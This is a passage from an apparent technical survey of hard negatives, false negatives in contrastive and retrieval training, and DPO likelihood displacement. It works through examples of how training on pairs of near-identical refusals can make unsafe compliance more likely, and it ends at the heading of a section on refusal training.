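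Robinson and colleagues therefore subtracted the weighted share of same-class items from the weighted distribution. To test the two ideas separately, they trained four networks on STL10: one with hard sampling, one with debiasing, one with both, and one with neither (plain SimCLR). The network with both had the highest accuracy. Hard sampling alone and debiasing alone did about equally well, and both beat plain SimCLR.

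With 510 negatives per image, the combined method beat SimCLR by 7.3 points on STL10 and the best debiased version by 3.2. It also took only 60 passes through the data to reach the accuracy that SimCLR reached in 400. On CIFAR10, another ten-class image set, the gain was slight and disappeared with larger numbers of negatives. For sentence embeddings, the researchers had to leave out the debiasing because it made training numerically unstable.

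Larger values of $\beta$ did not always improve the image networks. In another experiment, Robinson and colleagues used class labels to choose real same-class images for the correction, instead of altered copies of the anchor. Accuracy then rose with $\beta$ until it leveled off, even though the negatives still came from unlabeled data. This suggests that high $\beta$ had hurt accuracy because the original correction removed only part of the false negatives' influence, not because the negatives were hard.

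### Why the model's own mistakes make useful negatives

The usual argument for hard negatives is that easy ones produce almost no gradient. Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, gave a different reason, which is that hard negatives make the gradient point in a better direction. They considered tasks with a huge set of possible labels, such as deciding which of thousands of encyclopedia entries a phrase refers to. Ideally, training would compare the correct label with every other label, using the full probability

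$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s_\theta(x,y')}}.$$

That sum is expensive, so contrastive training compares the correct label with a small sample of negatives. The resulting gradient differs from the ideal one by a bias, which Zhang and Stratos wrote as

$$b(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \big(p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial s_\theta(x,y)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

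Here $\gamma_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that label $y$ gets into the small set of candidates and the model then picks it. The ideal gradient pushes down each label in proportion to the probability the model gives it. A uniform sample usually misses the few wrong labels that the model finds plausible, so they are pushed down too little. Drawing negatives from $p_\theta$ includes them at roughly the right rate. If the negatives are independent draws from the model and the model already matches the true distribution, the bias is exactly zero.

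Zhang and Stratos checked this in a synthetic task with 1,000 labels and four negatives per example. With hard negatives, the sampled loss stayed close to the full loss, and the bias vanished as the model improved. With random negatives, the sampled loss soon fell to nearly zero because the comparisons were trivial, while the bias remained.

The theorem also implies that false negatives do no systematic harm as long as every acceptable answer is also the positive for its share of the examples. Suppose that labels A and B are each correct half the time and that the model has learned this. When A is the positive, half the negatives drawn from the model will be B, which is an acceptable answer. But B is the positive just as often, and A is then drawn as a negative at the same rate, so the two effects cancel on average.

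So a judge who picked between our two refusals at random would add noise but give the model no lasting preference, provided both wordings came up often enough. A judge who slightly favored "I can't help with that" would break this symmetry, as would a single pair that the model sees repeatedly.

For a practical test, Zhang and Stratos used Zeshel, a dataset in which a model must link phrases to entries about fictional worlds it has not seen in training. They measured how often the correct entry was among the model's top 64 candidates:

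| Model | Random negatives | Hard negatives | Half of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One vector for each text | 81.80% | 84.87% | 84.16% |
| Up to eight vectors for each entry | 82.44% | 84.94% | 84.11% |
| One vector for each token | 87.62% | 88.68% | 89.62% |

Hard negatives also changed what the model relied on. When a passage mentioned the "destruction" of a city called Mournhold, the model trained on random negatives retrieved characters and places whose names appeared in the passage. The model trained with hard negatives found the right entry, "Sack of Mournhold". Zhang and Stratos suggest that matching words is enough to reject random entries but not hard ones. Near-target negatives can thus remove a shortcut, but they can also teach too broad a rule, as altered captions did with CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

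### Corrections for unlabeled pools and uneven rates

Two later methods relax assumptions behind the debiased loss. Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) start from positive-unlabeled learning, where some items are known positives and the rest have no label, in *Contrastive Learning with Negative Sampling Correction*. They point out that the supposed negatives aren't a sample of the whole dataset, because the known positives have been removed.

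Let $\alpha$ be the share of positives in the full data, and $c$ the fraction of those positives that carry a label. If the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives, the true-negative distribution is

$$p^-(x') = \frac{1-\alpha c}{1-\alpha}\,p^u(x') - \frac{\alpha(1-c)}{1-\alpha}\,p^+(x'),$$

where $p^u$ is the distribution of the unlabeled pool. When $c = 0$, this is the formula that Chuang and colleagues used. When $c = 1$, every positive has been found, the pool contains only true negatives and the subtraction disappears.

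On STL10 with SimCLR, the method reached an accuracy of 85.62%. The uncorrected baseline had 80.50%, the debiased loss 82.17% and the method of Robinson and colleagues 83.33%. The reason for the improvement is less clear than the numbers suggest, because the new formula is the old one with a different rate. Setting

$$\tau^+ = \frac{\alpha(1-c)}{1-\alpha c}$$

in the debiased loss gives the same two coefficients. The best setting on STL10, $\alpha = 0.15$ and $c = 0.1$, corresponds to a $\tau^+$ of about 0.137. The advantage over the debiased loss therefore probably comes from the values that a grid search found, or from other details of training. Changing $c$ between 0.01 and 0.1 made almost no difference to the best accuracy.

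The assumption of random labeling would cause more trouble in preference data, because a judge doesn't pick the winner at random from the acceptable responses. If judges favor longer or more formal answers, the chosen responses will be a skewed sample of the acceptable ones, and subtracting them will correct for the wrong distribution.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that all classes are equally common in *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*. They trained models to match chest X-rays with sentences from radiology reports. "Heart is enlarged" and "Cardiomegaly" describe the same condition, so an X-ray paired with one sentence is a false negative for the other. Each of the most common conditions appears in 10–25% of reports, while other conditions are rare, so assuming one fixed rate of false negatives will correct too little for some sentences and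 too much for others.

Their solution was to estimate a separate rate for each sentence from the probability that a language model gives it:

$$\eta(x) = a \cdot p_{\text{LM}}(x)^k.$$

A common phrase gets a high probability and therefore a large correction. The constants, $a = 0.2$ and $k = 0.35$, came from a grid search. The resulting rate replaces $\tau^+$ in the debiased loss.

| Correction | Classification (AUC) | Median rank of the correct match |
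|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.79 | 115 |
| Fixed rate of 0.05 | 0.80 | 104 |
| Fixed rate of 0.1 | 0.85 | 111 |
| Rate set for each sentence | 0.86 | 104 |

AUC measures how well the model separates X-rays with a condition from those without it, and a lower median rank means better retrieval. The higher fixed rate was better for classification and the lower one for retrieval, while the sentence-specific rate did well on both.

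The two tasks need different rates because they have different standards for what counts as a match. A classifier for enlarged hearts should treat every X-ray of an enlarged heart alike. A search for the X-ray that matches a particular sentence has to tell those X-rays apart, so an image that is a false negative for the classifier can be a useful near-target negative for the search. Deleting negatives that shared a common diagnosis with the positive also helped only classification, raising its score to 0.86 but leaving the median rank at 113.

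Outside this setting, a language model's probability for a response may not reliably indicate how many acceptable alternatives the response has. "I can't help with that" is common and has many acceptable substitutes, so the method would rightly correct strongly for it. But a rare, elaborate story also has many acceptable alternatives, and the method would hardly correct for it.

### Relabeling false negatives in search data

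Researchers in text search have usually tried to find individual false negatives rather than estimate how common they are. Training data for search engines pairs each query with one or two passages that a person marked as relevant. Developers use other highly ranked passages as hard negatives, though nobody has judged most of them. This breaks the symmetry that makes false negatives harmless in Zhang and Stratos's theorem, because a relevant passage that no annotator saw can appear many times as a negative and never as a positive.

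A common remedy is to score the candidates with a slower model that reads the query and passage together, then discard any that look relevant. *RocketQA* introduced this approach in 2021. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) lists an improvement from 81.9 to 84.1 on a set of real search questions when developers dealt with false negatives among hard-mined passages.

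In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained E5, a small retrieval model with 110 million parameters, on 15 search datasets containing 1.6 million training examples. They scored it with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Dropping 8 of the 15 datasets raised the average score on BEIR, a suite of search benchmarks, from 0.519 to 0.529. This shows that some of the data was harmful, but the dropped datasets differed from the others in many ways, so false negatives may not be the cause.

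The team then looked for false negatives in the seven datasets they had kept. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, read each query with its positive and negative passages and flagged negatives that seemed relevant. The more capable GPT-4o then reviewed the flagged examples. After this review, 326,301 of the 485,823 queries (67%) in MS MARCO, the largest dataset, had at least one false negative. The figure was 33% for Natural Questions and 3% for SciDocsRR, a set of scientific documents. The share of negatives that were false was much smaller in MS MARCO, because each query had about 25 negatives. Across the datasets, 58% of the affected queries had only one false negative.

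Thakur and colleagues compared three repairs by training E5 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. AIR-Bench is a second set of benchmarks, covering fields such as law and finance:

| Treatment of false negatives | E5, BEIR | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen, BEIR | Qwen, AIR-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left unchanged | 0.508 | 0.368 | 0.504 | 0.348 |
| Whole query discarded | 0.506 | 0.364 | Not tested | Not tested |
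| False negatives deleted | 0.511 | 0.374 | 0.502 | 0.348 |
| Relabeled as positives | 0.515 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.365 |

Deleting the false negatives tests their harm most directly, because it stops training from pushing relevant passages away from the query without adding anything. Deletion helped E5 a little and didn't help Qwen. Relabeling also gives the model extra examples of relevant passages, which seem to account for most of the improvement. The benefit was largest on benchmarks unlike the training data, where E5's average rose from 0.425 to 0.445. Scores fell on a few others, for example from 0.391 to 0.367 on Climate-FEVER, a benchmark about climate claims.

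The relabeling agreed only partly with human judges. On 670 query–passage pairs, kappa was 0.390 for GPT-4o and 0.320 for GPT-4o-mini. When one query asked which of two named magazines is about food, GPT-4o wrongly accepted passages about other food magazines. In another case, the original positive was wrong. The query asked when the leading professional ice hockey league began, and the positive passage gave 1997, the founding year of one of its teams, while the passage flagged as a false negative correctly gave 1917.

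### Separating better answers from partial ones

The relabeling above treats every relevant passage as a full positive. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also allows for passages that answer the query less well than the original positive. An open model, Qwen3-32B, first copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or reports that there is none. It then ranks the extracted answers.

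The method relabels negative passages as positives if their answers rank above the original positive. It removes passages with lower-ranked answers from the training data and keeps only those without an answer as negatives. For the query "meds that can cause irregular heartbeat", a passage about lithium contains a correct but partial answer, so the method removes it. Such a passage is the closest counterpart in search to a rejected response that is acceptable but slightly worse than the chosen one.

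E5's average on BEIR rose from 0.508 to 0.521 with both removal and relabeling. Choi and colleagues report 0.510 for removal alone and 0.511 for relabeling alone, and conclude that the two steps strengthen each other. The figure for relabeling alone is doubtful. The scores on all 16 benchmarks match, to three decimal places, those that Thakur and colleagues reported for a different treatment, which deleted the negatives that GPT-4o-mini had flagged. Separate training runs would hardly ever agree so closely, so the relabeling scores may be a copying error.

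The results for a second, larger retrieval model don't have this problem. Its average was 0.546 with the original data, 0.547 with removal, 0.551 with relabeling and 0.554 with both. The combined gain is roughly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the steps are compatible but gives little sign that either makes the other more effective. As in the earlier study, relabeling contributed more than removal.

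The method also depends on a capable labeling model. When Choi and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with the smaller Qwen3-8B, E5's average fell to 0.501, below its score with no cleaning. The smaller model agreed with human judges only modestly less, with a kappa of 0.312 against 0.373, but it much more often judged that a passage contained an answer. Out of ten negatives per query, it relabeled 3.1 as positives and removed 3.9 on average, against 1.6 and 2.2 for the larger model. That left only three negatives per query, so the retrieval model lost many useful hard negatives and gained some wrong positives.

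### When hard negatives made search worse

*WebFAQ 2.0* (Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of harm from hard negatives. The researchers collected questions and answers from websites in many languages and mined hard negatives for 1.25 million of the questions. For each of these, they found 200 answers with similar wording and reranked them with a stronger model. They then fine-tuned the same retrieval model with either random negatives or the four highest-ranked wrong answers.

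Random negatives gave the best scores in all six languages the researchers reported for MIRACL, a multilingual search benchmark. In English, the model scored 37.2 out of 100 with random negatives and 23.8 with the top four hard negatives. It had scored 30.6 before fine-tuning, so training with the hard negatives made it worse. Those negatives also lowered its scores in Indonesian, Korean and Russian.

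Dinzinger and colleagues attribute this to false negatives, which is plausible given the data. Nearly 60% of the questions and answers concern travel and hospitality, where many websites answer the same questions in almost the same words. The researchers had also stopped removing near-duplicate questions. When they discarded candidates with very high or very low reranker scores and sampled four of the rest, the gap to random negatives narrowed but did not close. This filter also made the negatives easier on average, so the reduction in false negatives may not explain all of the improvement.

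A different loss worked better in most of the languages other than English. Instead of treating each candidate as simply wrong, it trains the model to reproduce the reranker's difference in score between the positive and the candidate. Writing $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the reranker's scores and $s^+$ and $s^-$ for those of the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \big[(s^+ - s^-) - (r^+ - r^-)\big]^2.$$

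If the candidate is as good as the positive, a reliable reranker gives both about the same score, and the loss trains the model to do the same. The false negative then serves as an example of two equally good answers instead of an error. However, the approach depends on the reranker and lowered performance in English.

The contrast with Zeshel helps explain when hard negatives are useful. Each phrase in Zeshel refers to one particular entry, so even a very similar entry is usually wrong, and hard negatives improved every model that Zhang and Stratos tried. In WebFAQ, a question can have many good answers but the labels identify only one, so a search for hard negatives often returns correct answers. STL10 lies between these cases, with one in ten random negatives being false. Hard negatives still helped there, but raising their weight stopped helping when the correction was imperfect.

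Preference data covers the whole range. A math problem with one correct number resembles Zeshel if the checker accepts every way of writing that number. A request for a polite refusal is closer to WebFAQ because the nearest alternative to a good refusal is usually another good refusal.

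## What the preference loss does with two nearly identical responses

When a preference pair contains two good refusals, the DPO loss changes their relative odds, often by far more than any judge's preference would justify. It also changes the probability of every other response to the prompt, including compliance with the unsafe request.

### How a slight preference becomes a large one

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is right and enough people judge a pair to reveal $\gamma$, the true probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The difference between the two rewards is then $\log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. Putting this into the formula for the ideal model and dividing one response's probability by the other's gives

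$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In their paper on ties, Chen and colleagues use this formula from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) to work out what DPO should do with a tied pair. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the last factor is 1 for any $\beta$, so the odds should stay the same as in the reference model.

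Away from an exact tie, the factor grows quickly when $\beta$ is small:

| Judges who prefer the chosen response | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4,800 |

If the reference model gave our two refusals equal probability and 55% of judges preferred the first, the ideal model at $\beta = 0.1$ would give that one 88% of their combined probability. This can happen even if every label is correct. It happens because the objective favors high reward with only a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model, so reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model would have the same ideal. An acceptable plain refusal that is correctly judged worse than one with a helpful suggestion can therefore become very unlikely relative to it.

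### Why one label has no finite optimum

Most datasets don't measure $\gamma$, because they have one label per pair. If a share $\gamma$ of many labels favored $y_w$, the average loss would be

$$-\gamma \log \sigma(m) - (1-\gamma)\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = \gamma$. For a 55% preference, that is a reward margin of only 0.2. With a single label the second term disappears, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. A tie then looks the same as a unanimous verdict. Adding judges helps only gradually, since three judges who choose at random will still agree on a quarter of all ties.

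Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a general version of this. They assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum only as the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model, go to infinity. This holds for every positive $\beta$, which affects only how fast training approaches that limit. The chosen response needs only a nonzero probability, so a model can approach the minimum while putting nearly all its probability on text that never appeared in the training data.

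The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is supposed to slow training on pairs that the model already separates, but when $\beta$ is small, it does so very late. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 7.4-fold change in the odds produces a margin of 0.2, which is the ideal margin for a 55% preference. The weight is still 0.45 there, or 90% of its starting value, so training on a single label pushes the margin past this point almost as strongly as it began. The weight falls to 0.12 only after the odds have changed by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

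Real training rarely reaches the infinite optimum, which describes the direction of training better than its result. Training usually stops after a few passes through the data. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a pair elsewhere in which "I can't help with that" is the rejected response pushes the other way. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* also found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses. If the rejected response is 100 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, the odds must change 100-fold before the chosen one becomes more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, that means cutting the pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.49, and a million-fold gap would require cutting it to 0.22.

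### Where the lost probability goes

When likelihood displacement makes the chosen response less likely, other responses must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Both kinds appeared with very little training data. Each run used one prompt, which gave a statement to agree or disagree with, and one pair of single-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and made "Yes" more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely, so the answer kept its meaning.

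The explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden state, and each token $z$ has an output vector $u_z$. The probability of the token is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{u_z \cdot h}}{\sum_{z'} e^{u_{z'} \cdot h}}.$$

In the difference $\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)$ the denominators cancel and leave $(u_w - u_l)\cdot h$. To widen the margin, training therefore moves $h$ in the direction $u_w - u_l$. A small step in that direction changes the log-probability of any token $z$ in proportion to

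$$(u_z - \bar u)\cdot(u_w - u_l), \qquad \bar u = \sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,u_{z'}.$$

A token gains probability if its vector points along the difference more than the average vector does, regardless of whether it is a good answer.

Training changes the output vectors too. Writing $p_w$, $p_l$ and $p_z$ for the current probabilities, Razin and colleagues derived the full rate of change for the chosen token:

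$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_w) = \lambda\Big[A - (1 - p_w + p_l)\,u_w\cdot u_l - \sum_{z \neq y_w,\,y_l} p_z\,u_z\cdot(u_w - u_l)\Big].$$

The factor $\lambda$ is positive, and for DPO it equals $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The term

$$A = (1-p_w)\lVert u_w\rVert^2 + p_l\lVert u_l\rVert^2 + (1-p_w+p_l)\lVert h\rVert^2$$

is never negative, so it pushes the chosen token up. The next term pushes it down when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. The sum does so when other likely tokens point along the difference between them.

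The result applies to one prompt, one-token answers and very small training steps. It also assumes that training can move the hidden state freely, but in a real network the hidden states for different texts depend on the same parameters.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to an unsafe prompt, each a single token. The first coordinate of the output vectors roughly separates refusing from complying, and the second reflects some difference in style. The table gives the change in log-probability, to first order, when training moves the hidden state by one unit, either for a pair that rejects the other refusal or for a pair that rejects compliance:

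| Response | Output vector | Probability | Change if the other refusal is rejected | Change if compliance is rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chosen refusal | (2, 1) | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Other refusal | (2, 2) | 0.3 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| Compliance | (−1, −2) | 0.2 | +2.7 | −3.6 |

When the pair contains two refusals, the direction of training is $(2,1) - (2,2) = (0,-1)$, because the first coordinate is the same in both and cancels. Subtracting the average output vector, $(1.4, 0.7)$, from the chosen refusal's vector gives $(0.6, 0.3)$, so the chosen refusal changes by $(0.6, 0.3)\cdot(0,-1) = -0.3$. The same calculation gives −1.3 for the rejected refusal and +2.7 for compliance. The margin between the refusals grows by 1, as the loss requires, but compliance gains the most.

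These figures are accurate only for small steps. Over a full unit step, the actual changes are about −1.5, −2.5 and +1.5, and compliance rises from 20% to 87%.

When the rejected answer is compliance, the direction is $(3,3)$, scaled to one unit. Both refusals gain, and the refusal outside the pair gains more than the chosen one. The model learns to refuse in general from a true negative here, while from a false negative it learns a stylistic distinction that happens to favor compliance.

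If the third answer were another refusal with the same vector, the same numbers would describe a harmless change of wording.

The example leaves out changes to the output vectors. With these vectors and probabilities, $h$ must be about (0.82, −0.51). If the output vectors learned at the same rate as the hidden state, the $\lVert h\rVert^2$ term would add about 0.74 to the chosen refusal's change, turning it into a gain of about 0.4. But compliance would still gain about 2.5, so a model can become less safe without any likelihood displacement.

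For the chosen refusal to become less likely, the hidden state would have to move about two and a half times as fast as the output vectors. This seems plausible in a large network, where many layers contribute to the hidden state. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden state stays fixed, training on one pair of single-token answers can never make the chosen token less likely.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

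A response of several tokens has a hidden state before each one. Razin and colleagues found that displacement then also depends on how similar the hidden states of the two responses are. They summarized this in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}}, \qquad H_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_l^{<k}}.$$

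Here $h_{x,\,y^{<k}}$ is the hidden state after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of a response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response.

The score simplifies the theory. In the full result, the similarity between each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to one.

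Length affects the score as well. If both responses passed through identical hidden states, the score would be zero. If the rejected response passed through them twice, $H_l$ would double and the score would rise to $\lVert H_w\rVert^2$, although the responses would be no more alike. A normalized version uses averages instead of sums, and gives zero in both cases:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \frac{H_w\cdot H_l}{|y_w||y_l|} - \frac{\lVert H_w\rVert^2}{|y_w|^2}.$$

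To test the original score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs selected by score. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring sets they became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Neither did the similarity of the two responses' final hidden states. A filter based on wording could therefore miss the pairs that cause the most displacement.

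Pairs like the one in our running example, with two refusals or two compliant answers, also tended to have higher normalized scores than pairs with one of each, and training on either kind made models refuse less often. But the score predicts only how much probability the chosen response will lose. Razin and colleagues could not say in general which longer responses will gain probability.

### What happens to shared words

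Fisch and colleagues studied a much simpler model, in which similarity depends only on wording. Their bag-of-words model ignores word order and gives each word $i$ a score $\theta_i$. If $c(y)$ lists how often each word occurs in a response of $n$ words, then

$$\log \pi(y) = c(y)\cdot\theta - n\log\sum_i e^{\theta_i}.$$

If two responses have equal length, the last term cancels in the difference between their log-probabilities. If all scores start at zero, training moves them in the direction of the difference in word counts, so $\theta = \tau\,[c(y_w) - c(y_l)]$, where $\tau$ grows as training continues.

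Our two refusals have five words each and use eight different words between them. "Can't", "help" and "that" get a score of $\tau$, while "won't", "assist" and "this" get $-\tau$. "I" and "with" occur in both responses, so their scores stay at zero. If these eight words are the whole vocabulary, the chosen refusal has log-probability

$$\log \pi(y_w) = 3\tau - 5\log\big(3e^{\tau} + 2 + 3e^{-\tau}\big).$$

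The chosen refusal first becomes about 3.7 times as likely, but it falls below its starting probability once $\tau$ passes about 2.3 and keeps falling. Probability moves to strings made only of "can't", "help" and "that". At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair still has a weight of about 0.2 when the chosen refusal drops below its starting probability, so the loss still drives substantial updates.

Fisch and colleagues proved that under DPO in this model, an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls from the start. They conclude that the probability itself plummets, but the example shows that it can rise first.

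The chosen refusal loses more probability when the two responses are more similar. If the rejected response were "I won't help with that", only one word would differ. The chosen refusal's log-probability would eventually fall by about 4 for each unit of $\tau$, instead of 2, and $\tau$ would grow faster because the margin would widen more slowly. A real language model predicts words in context and is unlikely to end up repeating "help". But it is trained on the same kind of difference, which does not directly reward it for keeping what the two responses share.

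### Gradient entanglement and correctly labeled pairs

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe displacement without assuming anything about how the model is built. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. For a small DPO step on one pair,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \propto \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2,$$

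with the same positive factor in both. The change in each response depends on the gradient of the other, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

Suppose the chosen response's gradient has length 2, the rejected one's has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their dot product is then 4.8. The chosen response changes by $4 - 4.8 = -0.8$ and the rejected one by $4.8 - 9 = -4.2$, so both become less likely while the margin grows. If the lengths were swapped, both would become more likely. That would be a failure if the rejected response were dangerous, but not if it were a second good refusal. If the gradients had equal lengths, the chosen response could not become less likely, however similar the gradients were. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient.

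All of this happens whether or not the label is right. To show how shared text causes entanglement, Yuan and colleagues analyzed two responses that differ in one token and then continue identically. After one training step, the chosen response's differing token becomes more likely, while the tokens that follow it become less likely. The longer the shared ending, the more probability the whole chosen response loses. They assumed that training adjusts the probabilities at each position directly, and that the shared ending is at least as likely after the chosen token as after the rejected one.

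They tested the idea by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. Every chosen response gave the correct label and every rejected one gave the opposite label, so the data contained no deliberate false negatives. When the answers were just "Positive." and "Negative.", training made the chosen one more likely. When both answers ended in "sentiment", training made the chosen one less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

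The pattern matched the theory better than the measured gradients did. In both cases where the chosen response's probability fell, the gradients' lengths and dot products implied that it should rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their first-order approximation was too loose.

Pairs for other prompts can also lower the probability of a correctly chosen response. Suppose one pair correctly marks a refusal as chosen for an unsafe prompt, and another correctly marks the same refusal as rejected for a question about killing a frozen computer process. In the single-token theory of Razin and colleagues, the second pair usually also lowers the probability of refusing the unsafe prompt, and the effect is stronger when the two prompts have similar hidden states. In this way, a boundary failure can spread to prompts where the rejected answer would be right.

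### A condition for keeping the chosen response

DPO always gives the two gradients equal weight, but other losses do not. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write a training step in the general form $d_w g_w - d_l g_l$, where the loss determines the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$. If the cosine $c$ between the gradients is positive, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

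$$c\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}.$$

In the example with gradients of length 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if the ratio of their weights is between 1.2 and about 1.9. DPO's ratio is 1, so both responses fall. With a ratio of 1.5, the chosen response would rise by 1.2 and the rejected one would fall by 1.8. Above that range, both would rise, which can happen when a loss includes an extra reward for the chosen response.

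The range narrows as the gradients become more similar. At a cosine of 0.99, it runs only from about 1.49 to 1.52, so near-identical responses are the hardest to treat in this way. The condition is also an approximation for very small steps on one pair, while practical training uses batches of pairs and optimizers that rescale the gradients.

Chen and colleagues based a method called reward calibration on this condition. It estimates the gradient lengths during training and keeps the ratio near the middle of the range. The chosen response kept its probability more often, but benchmark results were mixed. The average score for Qwen2.5-7B trained with DPO rose from 44.80 to 45.28, while scores with several other losses hardly changed.

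Mistral-7B's much larger gain, from 24.26 to 36.44, is harder to interpret. The uncalibrated DPO baseline has exactly the same scores on three of six benchmarks as a model that was trained with another loss and got every arithmetic problem wrong. The baseline may come from a failed run or contain a reporting error.

The condition also sets the wrong goal for false negatives. Chen and colleagues want to preserve the chosen response while suppressing the rejected one, though they note that this is not always best. When the two are equally good refusals, the odds between them should not change under the ideal-odds formula, and suppressing the second would make an acceptable answer less likely. The condition doesn't cover responses outside the pair either. In the three-response example with trainable output vectors, the chosen refusal became more likely and the other less likely, as the condition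 requires, but compliance gained the most.

### When displacement is harmless

Sometimes the chosen response should become less likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses often comes before preference training and can concentrate probability on one wording, as with the "Yes" that started at 0.99. If preference training then spreads some of that probability over good paraphrases, the model loses nothing of value. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) partly attributes displacement to this kind of spreading. When the information a model learns from preferences has high entropy, meaning it is spread over many responses, training smooths the model's distribution and makes individual responses less likely.

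The probability of one exact text is also a poor guide to what a model will write. In the summarization experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the chosen summaries had log-probabilities of roughly −105 to −150, so the models would almost never have produced those exact summaries, before or after training. A drop in log-probability matters only if good summaries in general have become less likely.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved models' ability to follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign when many answers are acceptable. In mathematics, where only a few responses are correct, they expect almost any displacement to be harmful.

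## Experiments that train language models on nearly tied pairs

According to the theory of displacement, training on two similar responses can raise the probability of a third that is worse than both. Experiments on single words and on refusals confirm this. In translation, summarization and general chat, the damage is milder. Training on nearly tied pairs usually improves a model little, and sometimes the model improves less than it would have without them.

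### Pairs of single words

Razin and colleagues ran their single-word experiments on three models, after briefly fine-tuning each one on the chosen words. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
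| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes", "yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "No", "never", "maybe", other forms of "sure" |

When the two words were opposites, the lost probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, but when they were close in meaning, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning. The last row is a simple example of a false negative. "Yes" would have been as good an answer as "Sure", and rejecting "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely.

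Larger falls did not reliably cause more harm. The largest fall in the table left the answer's meaning intact, while the smallest made Gemma-2B more likely to give the opposite answer. Results were similar when Razin and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and when they replaced DPO with IPO, a related preference loss.

### Training models to refuse

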